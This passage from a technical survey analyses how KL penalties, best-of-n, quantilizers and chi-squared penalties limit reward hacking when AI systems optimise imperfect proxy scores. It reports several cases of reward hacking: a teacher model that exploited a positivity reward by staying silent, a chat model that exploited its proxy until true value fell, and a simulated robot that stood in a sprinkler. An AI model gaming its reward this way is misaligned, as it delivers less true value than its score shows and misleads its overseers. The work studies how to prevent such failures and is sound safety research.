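The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution can be derived by ranking each output by u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. The best of n draws has rank u or below only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density ratio of n × uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u over those outputs is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 nats for n = 100.

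Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if best-of-n returns the better one every time, its density ratio is 2 and its KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence in the sales example, where best-of-7 has a true divergence of 0.56 nats and the formula gives 1.09.

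The error comes from drawing the same output more than once, so it is small when every output is unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 26 draws from a model whose most likely reply has a probability of one in a million, this limit is about 0.001 nats. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on "What is the capital of France?", a question with few likely answers, the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to more realistic scores and shows that the formula is exact when outputs vary continuously and no two share a score.

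The formula can only overstate the distance, so published comparisons that rely on it, if anything, make best-of-n look worse than it is. If a developer uses the formula to stay within a KL budget, the true distance will also be within the budget.

Researchers often judge these methods by *win rate*, the chance that a system's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution, with a tie counting as half a win. Best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). It gets n draws and its opponent gets one. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

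### The score each method buys for the same divergence

If the score is normally distributed under the base distribution, with standard deviation σ, the KL optimum shifts the distribution up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the average score rises by σ × √(2 KL), which is 2.15 standard deviations at 2.3 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same divergence, ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, because each action it can take is 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Its average score is the mean of the top tenth of the normal distribution, which is 1.75 standard deviations above the base mean.

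| Method at about 2.3 nats | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Win rate | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL optimum (β = 0.47σ) | 2.15 | 93.5% | No limit |
| Best-of-26 | 1.98 | 96.3% | 26 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 1.75 | 95.0% | 10 |

No method can beat the KL optimum's average score at this divergence. Mroueh proves that the gain is at most σ × √(2 KL) whenever the tails of the score are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A better training algorithm cannot raise this limit, because at a given divergence the limit depends only on how scores are spread under the base distribution. The bound partly explains why scores in real training runs rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence, which Korbak and colleagues had said the Bayesian view could not yet explain. At that rate, doubling the gain in score takes four times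 as many nats.

The KL optimum gets its extra score from the far end of the distribution. At a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, it makes an action that scores four standard deviations above average about 530 times as likely as it is among people, and the ratio keeps growing at higher scores. The quantilizer, at the same KL divergence, makes that action ten times as likely. The chi-squared divergence is 99 for the KL optimum and 9 for the quantilizer.

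The ranking changes if designers care about win rate. The highest win rate for a given divergence comes from applying the exponential tilt to each action's percentile rank rather than its score. At 2.3 nats this gives a win rate of 96.3%, which best-of-26 matches to the first decimal place. Beirami and colleagues also found the two methods nearly equal in a small model with three outputs and in a limiting case where every output is very unlikely. In both, best-of-n beat a system that keeps drawing outputs until one passes a fixed threshold, which is one way to build a quantilizer.

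The threshold method does better when computation is limited. If one draw in ten passes the threshold, it needs ten draws on average and has a win rate of 95%, compared with 91% for best-of-10, which also uses ten draws. The quantilizer also achieves a higher score for a given limit on harm, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies. When the density ratio can't exceed 10, the quantilizer raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations and best-of-10 raises it by 1.54.

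Two methods with similar scores could choose quite different actions, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the square-root results do not show how close best-of-n comes to the KL optimum. Yang and colleagues give a way to measure this. If a method has the same KL divergence from the base distribution as the optimum, its divergence from the optimum equals its shortfall in average score divided by β. In the normal example, this divergence is about 0.35 nats for best-of-26 and 0.84 nats for the quantilizer.

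They also prove that the gap between best-of-n and the KL optimum becomes negligible for very long outputs if n is the exponential of the KL budget. Their proof assumes that the symbols in the output are independent and that the score is a sum over symbols, neither of which is true of real text. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to outputs in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. At small budgets the equivalence is rough. For a budget of 2.3 nats, the exponential is 10, but best-of-10 uses only 1.4 nats, and a developer needs 26 draws to use the whole budget. For a given n, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate β under strong assumptions, which for large n is close to σ/√(2 ln n). This falls so slowly as n grows that imitating a much weaker penalty takes many more draws.

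### Rare events under a KL budget

A cap on the density ratio gives a direct answer to the question of how likely a rare disaster can become. A KL budget gives a much weaker one. Suppose an event has probability p among people and probability x under the system. If we sort all actions into those that cause the event and those that do not, and compare only the totals, the KL divergence cannot increase. (This is the data-processing inequality, which Mroueh uses to prove the best-of-n formula.) So

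x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

The left side contains x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which is never less than −ln 2, and (1 − x) ln(1/(1 − p)), which is never negative. Replacing them with those minimum values and rearranging gives a simple limit:

x ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The limit depends on the base probability only through its logarithm, so making an event a thousand times rarer among people lowers the limit by far less than a factor of a thousand. For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/p) is 13.8. A budget of 10 nats therefore limits its probability to (10 + ln 2)/13.8, or 77%, and solving the exact inequality lowers this only to 76%.

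| KL divergence | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event under a KL budget | Under best-of-n | Under a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 nats | 20% | 0.0026% | 0.001% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 0.04% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

At a divergence of 10 nats, the quantilizer's density ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it can raise a one-in-a-million probability to at most 2.2%. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. The gap between the quantilizer's limit and what a 10-nat budget alone allows is greater for events that people practically never cause. If an event's base probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the budget allows it about 1% of the time, while the quantilizer limits its probability to e⁻⁹⁹⁰.

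The KL optimum with a 10-nat budget reaches the 76% exactly if the score is one for the event and zero for everything else, so the figure is not just a weakness of the proof. Under a more ordinary, normally distributed score, the KL optimum still takes a harmful action 39% of the time if the harmful actions are the top-scoring millionth. As with a quantilizer, the danger disappears if the harmful actions score no better than average, because optimising the score then doesn't make them more likely.

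Cohen and colleagues write that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base distribution, the KL constraint "ensures they remain very unlikely". Impossible outcomes do stay impossible at any finite KL divergence, but unlikely ones are guaranteed to stay very unlikely only if the KL budget is very small. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand, for example, requires a budget of no more than about 0.006 nats.

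Cohen and colleagues' own experiments used far larger budgets of 10 and 20 nats. A language model played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Empty replies counted as neutral, and the model learned to exploit this by staying silent. The switch to silence used most of its budget, but continuing to say nothing added almost no divergence. The model switched almost completely with 20 nats and partly with 10. Averaged over the conversation, 10 nats is only 0.04 per token, which looks like close imitation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure total divergence rather than the average per token.

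### Which errors each penalty guards against

Almost any sensible penalty is optimal against some worst case, so a proof that a method is optimal in this sense is not enough reason to use it. Designers also have to consider whether that worst case resembles the errors they expect in their score.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) analyses the worst case for the KL penalty. An adversary subtracts d(a) from each action's score, where d(a) can be negative, but must keep the average of exp(d(a)/β) over the base distribution at or below one. Maximising the average score under the worst permitted change is equivalent to maximising J. Under any permitted change, the system's average altered score is at least E_s[U] − β KL(s‖p).

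In the sales example with β = 4.55, the assistant pads half the time. The adversary's best reply takes 7.3 points off the padded day and adds 2.7 to the honest one. Both then score 92.7, which is the guaranteed value, and the assistant has nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. But the hidden harm on the padded day is actually 60 points, far more than the adversary could take off, so the assistant's true value is 65.

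Because of the exponential in the rule, the adversary can take at most β ln(1/p) off the score of an action with base probability p, which is 13.8β for a one-in-a-million action. The adversary that a quantilizer guards against is limited only by the average hidden cost k, so it can put a hidden cost of a million times k on the same action. The KL penalty therefore suits designers who believe that large errors are exponentially rare among human actions, and it can fail badly when the score has heavy-tailed errors. The quantilizer suits designers who know little beyond the average and worry that a few unusual actions might be disastrous, though they must accept a lower score.

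A quantilizer is also the optimal policy under one kind of penalty. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) penalise a system only for the part of each density ratio that exceeds a limit M, and make the penalty as large as the highest possible score. They prove that the best policy samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

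They measure the score's errors by how often it picks the wrong winner between two ordinary outputs. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The density ratio can multiply the errors by up to n, so if the score misjudges one pair in a hundred, the true win rate of best-of-n is at least n/(n + 1) − n/100. This guarantee peaks at 81% for n = 9, falls to 67% for n = 30 and disappears by n = 100. For a quantilizer that samples from the top seventh, the same reasoning guarantees about 86%. Drawing more samples does not weaken that guarantee, because the density ratio depends on the fraction chosen and not on the number of samples. With best-of-n, a developer who uses more computation to draw more samples also optimises harder.

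If designers instead know that the average *squared* error of the score is small, and they care about average true value, theory supports using a chi-squared penalty. But Sriraman and Block show that this penalty can do arbitrarily worse than the quantilizer when performance is measured by win rate.

Some measures of distance are unsuitable for safety under almost any assumption. One is total variation, the amount of probability that the system moves from some actions to others. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest score become more likely. A system allowed to move 5% of its probability would put all 5% on the top-scoring action, even if no human has ever taken it.

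## Errors in the score and the point where more optimisation does harm

When a system optimises an imperfect score, true value usually rises with the score at first, then levels off, and may end up below what the base distribution delivers. The turning point depends on how extreme the errors in the score can be and on whether they occur mostly in bad actions. Designers can often find it by measurement, but only if they can check true value independently.

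### Why true value rises and then falls

For a KL-regularised system there is an exact rule. As before, the optimal system gives each action a probability proportional to p(a) × exp(tU(a)), where t = 1/β measures how hard it optimises. Differentiating its average true value with respect to t gives

dE_s[V]/dt = Cov_s(U, V)

The right side is the covariance of score and true value among the actions the system currently takes. Optimising harder raises true value while this covariance is positive and lowers it once the covariance turns negative. How well the score tracks true value in human behaviour determines only how quickly true value rises or falls at the start.

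Suppose 70% of salespeople's days are ordinary and score 90, while 29.9% include an extra genuine order and score 96. The remaining 0.1% are padded and, as before, score 100 with a hidden cost of 60.

| β | Days with a genuine extra order | Padded days | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation) | 29.9% | 0.1% | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 65.3% | 0.6% | 94.0 | 93.6 | 0.28 |
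| 2 | 87.6% | 2.2% | 95.5 | 94.2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.4% | 96.6 | 87.4 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 99.6 | 45.1 | 6.08 |

At first the assistant replaces ordinary days with genuine orders. Once few ordinary days are left, it can raise the score further only by replacing genuine orders with forgeries. True value peaks near β = 2.3, and by β = 1 the assistant does worse than the salespeople. The average score keeps rising down the table, so a manager who watched only the score would not see that true value had started to fall.

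### The first measured curves

Measuring this effect with human judges takes a great many judgements, because small differences must be estimated at many levels of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. Developers normally train a *reward model* to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its output as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues defined true value as the score given by a reward model with 6 billion parameters, their "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

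They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(A − Bd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(A − B ln d)

A and B are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. A controls the initial climb and B the decline. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, and the second must be wrong very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

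According to the formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = A/(2B) and falls to zero at d = A/B, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1) and falls to zero when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

B fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so larger proxies tolerated more optimisation. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model itself larger had less effect than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

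Gao and colleagues attribute A and B to different kinds of Goodhart's law. In the mildest kind, the score is true value plus independent noise, and true value rises by less than the score does. If both parts are normally distributed, each extra point of score adds Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(noise)) points of true value. That fraction is always positive, so this kind of error can't make true value fall. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the score keeps rising with length well past the point where extra length helps.

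Two of their findings are relevant to using KL divergence as a safety measure. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain and the same decline, so a KL budget that is right for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, on which it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this last result may depend on the training settings.

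The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

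The main weakness of all these experiments is that they use a gold model in place of a person, so any mistake the gold and proxy models share counts as true value. Using a similar set-up, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a language model optimised hard enough could exploit even their "true" reward model. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

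### Choosing where to stop

The best-of-n curve suggests a way to choose n. Dividing it by d gives a straight line, R/d = A − Bd, so in principle two measurements of true value are enough to estimate A and B. Suppose human judges find a gain of 0.8 at 6 draws (1 nat) and 1.2 at 147 draws (4 nats). Then A is 1 and B is 0.2, and the predicted peak is a gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws.

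Under this formula, a developer who stops at half the nats needed to reach the peak, which here takes only 61 draws, still gets 91% of the maximum gain. Using twice as many nats as the peak requires gives 83%, and using four times as many gives no gain. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore aim well below it.

The right amount of optimisation also depends on how much data the proxy learned from, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe as neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for it. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the designers have M comparisons between pairs of answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true value is at most

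σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The KL part is the square-root limit from the previous section. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The designers know nothing about any other answers, so at best they can choose the best relevant answer they have compared, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average. The formula implies that a KL budget well beyond ln(pM) is useless. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 12.6 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt, but 5.7 nats if only one in a thousand is. Nobody knows the right p for a real system, so the rule is more useful for working out how a budget should grow with data than for setting one.

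To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain rose in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, because the experiment kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000.

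Their theorem predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues found a decline. The proxy in the proof is the average true value of each answer given all the comparisons. The expected true value of whatever the system picks then equals its expected proxy score, so more optimisation never hurts. True value falls only if the proxy overrates some of the answers it ranks highest, as a neural network can when it extrapolates from limited data.

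This is the reason for *pessimism*, which means lowering the score wherever it is unreliable. A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This makes it harder for an answer to score well by exploiting one model's mistake, but it doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a system trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. They also list a pessimistic method, published by Audrey Huang and colleagues in 2025, among those that soften the decline.

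### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks when a KL penalty protects true value. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, which earlier sections called the "hidden cost" and which may be negative. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

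They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a system can have an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a system:

1. Choose a high threshold T.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above T to c/T, for some constant c, and scale down all the others to make room.
3. These outputs score more than T and occur a fraction c/T of the time, so they add at least about c to the average score.
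4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/T) × ln(1/P), where P is the probability of exceeding T under the base distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than T, so the divergence goes to zero as T increases.

The table shows this calculation for c = 10. The base probability of scoring above T is 1/T³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−T) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold T | How often the system exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
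|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 100,000,000 |

The average score rises by at least about 10 in every row. With a light tail, this rise always takes about 10 nats, however the system arranges it in time or size. With a heavy tail, the rise takes almost no nats if the system produces the extreme outputs rarely enough.

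If true value has a light tail, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is near zero, so almost all of the extra score must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem the system ends up no better than the base model and not necessarily worse. No choice of β prevents it, because the gain in score has no limit while the penalty goes to zero. A fixed KL budget doesn't reliably prevent it either, because the system can make its exploits more extreme without making them more frequent. Kwa and colleagues argue that true value is then likely to end up near the base level.

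When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, by contrast, loosening the penalty raises true value, without limit if V has no upper limit. The optimal system reweights each output by exp(tU), which equals exp(tV) × exp(tX). Since V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the system achieves the same true value as if it had optimised V directly with the same β. The optimum exists for every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do. The errors still waste some of the divergence. If V and X are normal with equal spread, half of it comes from selecting for error.

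The problem extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the system's choices falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. This is because an extremely high score is then almost certainly due to a large error, while the output's true value is probably ordinary. Under these conditions, a quantilizer with a tiny q would have a higher limit on harm and no gain in true value.

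To test which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for texts that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

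These results suggest that the errors of those two models have light tails. The search covered very little of the space of possible texts, so the results do not rule out heavy tails elsewhere, and other rewards, such as trading profits, are naturally heavy-tailed. A designer can remove the danger by capping the score, but a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

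### Errors that depend on true value

Light tails alone can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because errors in real reward models are not independent of true value. The features that make a proxy overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. If errors are independent of true value under the base distribution, any method that consistently gives more weight to higher scores does at least as well as the base on average, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. For a given error, a better action has a higher score, so the method can't make good actions rarer relative to bad ones. This applies to quantilizers, best-of-n and the KL optimum. Independent errors can therefore cancel the gains from optimisation, but a system that ends up below the base average, like the assistant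 in the sales example, must have errors concentrated in bad actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised a chat model against a proxy without any penalty, its true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2, which is strong evidence of such errors.

A weaker assumption is that the score is right on average at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues show that this is not enough. Suppose true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the score is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it has large random errors that average zero. Almost all extremely high scores then belong to middling outputs. Selecting for them can't raise average true value without limit, as it would if the errors were independent. (The paper gives the limit as zero. It should be one, because the better outputs within the middling range need a smaller error to reach a given score.)

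More recent work sorts the possibilities by comparing the tails of the error and of true value. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who studied the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks:

- In *benign* Goodhart, true value has the heavier tail, and further optimisation remains useful.
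- In *weak* Goodhart, the correlation falls to zero, and further optimisation is useless.
- In *strong* Goodhart, the correlation becomes negative, and further optimisation lowers true value, in some cases without limit.

The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are so complex that errors can grow in many directions, and that nobody can know in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that optimisation needs a limit fixed on principle. Their case for a limit is good, but they underestimate what designers can know. Gao and colleagues predicted the curve well beyond the range of their data, because they could measure the gold score at lower levels of optimisation. The argument is strongest where nobody can check true value, or where the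 first serious failure would be irreversible.

### A bound from chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence gives a guarantee that does not require independence, light tails or non-negative hidden cost. The system's extra hidden cost, compared with people's, is

E_s[c] − E_p[c] = Σ p(a) × [s(a)/p(a) − 1] × [c(a) − E_p[c]]

This is the average, under human behaviour, of a product of two brackets. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the product of the brackets' root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square of the first is √χ², and that of the second is σ_c, the standard deviation of hidden cost under the base distribution. Therefore

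E_s[c] − E_p[c] ≤ √χ² × σ_c

In the original sales example, where the system pads half the time, chi-squared is 1.78 and the hidden cost has a standard deviation of 18, so the bound is 1.33 × 18 = 24. The system's actual extra cost is also 24, because the bound is exact when there are only two possible actions.

Unlike the quantilizer theorem, this bound allows the score to omit benefits as well as harms. Carey's proof that only exact imitation is safe in that setting relies on harms and benefits that can be arbitrarily large, which a known standard deviation rules out. The bound also covers the heavy-tailed construction above, since chi-squared increases enormously in the cases where KL goes to zero, as the table shows.

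The designers have to know the standard deviation, though, which is harder to estimate than the average because it depends more on rare extremes. In the firm with 1,000 plans, one of which does 1,000 points of harm, the standard deviation is 31.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9, which limits the extra harm to 95 points, whereas the cap on its density ratio limits it to 9. If every plan did about 1 point of harm, with a standard deviation of 1, the chi-squared bound would be tighter, at 3 points.

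Laidlaw and colleagues turn this inequality into a lower bound on true value. Let u and v be the score and true value of an action, each measured in standard deviations from its base average, and let r be their correlation under the base policy. For any positive r, the theorem states that

E_s[v] ≥ (1/r) × (E_s[u] − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

This follows from applying the short bound to u − rv, the part of the score that true value does not account for. This part has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy, so the system can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). The rest of the gain in score must come from true value.

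Suppose the score is normally distributed and its correlation with true value is 0.9. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a guaranteed gain of 0.40 standard deviations of true value. As q decreases, the guarantee rises to 0.59 at q = 0.2, then falls to 0.18 at q = 0.05 and −1.9 at q = 0.01. The KL optimum at 2.3 nats has a guarantee of −2.4, while a quantilizer with the same KL divergence (q = 0.1) has a guarantee of 0.50. The KL optimum does worse because it puts much more weight on the far tail, where a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is least informative about true value.

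The theorem also suggests maximising the average score minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the score times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The best policy under this penalty increases an action's density ratio linearly with its score, rather than exponentially, and drops actions that score too low. The penalty is a form of pessimism because it subtracts the largest average error consistent with the measured correlation.

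### Comparing actions or visited states

When a system makes many decisions in a row, designers have to choose what to compare. Language-model training usually compares the probabilities of the next action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a system is in each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Their bound holds for occupancy measures, and they prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a similar guarantee, because small departures can add up, as they did in the diabetes simulation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

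Nobody can directly calculate the divergence between occupancy measures in a complex environment. The researchers therefore trained a second network to distinguish the system's situations and actions from those of the base policy. They used this network's output, which estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, to reduce the reward for unusual behaviour.

They tested the method in five environments, including the traffic and diabetes simulations described earlier. In the pandemic simulation, the system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In the chat task, the true score comes from a large reward model and the proxy from a small one. In the tomato world, a robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The table gives median true scores over five runs, with the traffic and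 diabetes scores in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
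| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true score | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every system did far worse than its base policy. In the diabetes simulation, penalties on actions prevented this but brought no improvement, while penalties on visited states achieved most of the possible improvement. The choice between KL and chi-squared usually mattered less. In the chat task, the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better than chi-squared when the researchers compared only the states visited.

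These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers identified using the true score. A designer without the true score could easily choose a worse strength. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may be more useful in practice than the small differences at the optimum. The pandemic result shows the limits of the approach, since even the best bounded system was much closer to the base policy than to one trained on the true score.

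### How accurate an objective would have to be

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that no test of average accuracy can guarantee that a score is accurate enough for designers to optimise it as hard as they like. In one of their models, human values vary continuously over possible states of the world, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes the test if the fraction of sampled states in which it differs from human values by more than a tolerance α is less than δ. However small α and δ are, some score passes the test and still leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct such a score by essentially copying the human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state.

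Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such scores exist, and that the one in their proof is not natural. They expect most natural scores to be well aligned if the test is strict. But they also show a related result without any spike, in which an agent cares about everything people care about and still trades those things off badly. For example, a restaurant manager might value both meals served and customer satisfaction but give up all the satisfaction to serve more meals.

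Testing a score's average accuracy becomes meaningful again when optimisation is limited. If the designers test the score on the base distribution, a quantilizer has at most a δ/q probability of landing in the badly scored states. Its average true value is therefore at least its average score minus (α + δ/q). With a tolerance of α = 0.01, a failure rate of δ = one in a million and q = 0.01, the average true value is at most 0.0101 below the average score. This bound doesn't hold for a maximiser, because it can put all its probability on the badly scored states.

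Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a safe score would have to contain. Their agent knows exactly how the world works and maximises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with two other agents. The first has no information about the world or human wishes and is mostly harmless; an untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable but optimises an arbitrary goal, and could leave the world worthless. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values these two agents would produce.

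To keep the agent above the threshold, the score must contain at least this much information about people's true preferences:

(1/a) × D

D is the KL divergence between two coin-flip distributions. The probability of heads is the safety threshold in one and slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary goal in the other. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. a is the highest probability, averaged over the possible worlds, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If a is small, any single good outcome the designers name will probably be unattainable, so they need a list of roughly 1/a alternatives.

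Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal is worth one in a million, and a is also one in a million. D is then about 9 bits, so the score needs about 9 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues used would fall short by a factor of 30. But if both figures were one in a hundred, about 230 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are far larger. In their example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

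The theorem depends on strong independence assumptions. The value of each outcome must be independent of the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. People's preferences must also be independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption by grouping outcomes, so that all outcomes in a group have the same value but different groups remain independent. They argue that *a* would stay small even then, if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. But real preferences have much more structure. A short instruction such as "Do not cut off the hospitals" rules out an enormous number of otherwise dissimilar outcomes, and a language model's training text contains a great deal about what people want. The theorem makes precise how a fixed goal could fail, but it doesn't establish that the required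 amount of information is unobtainable.

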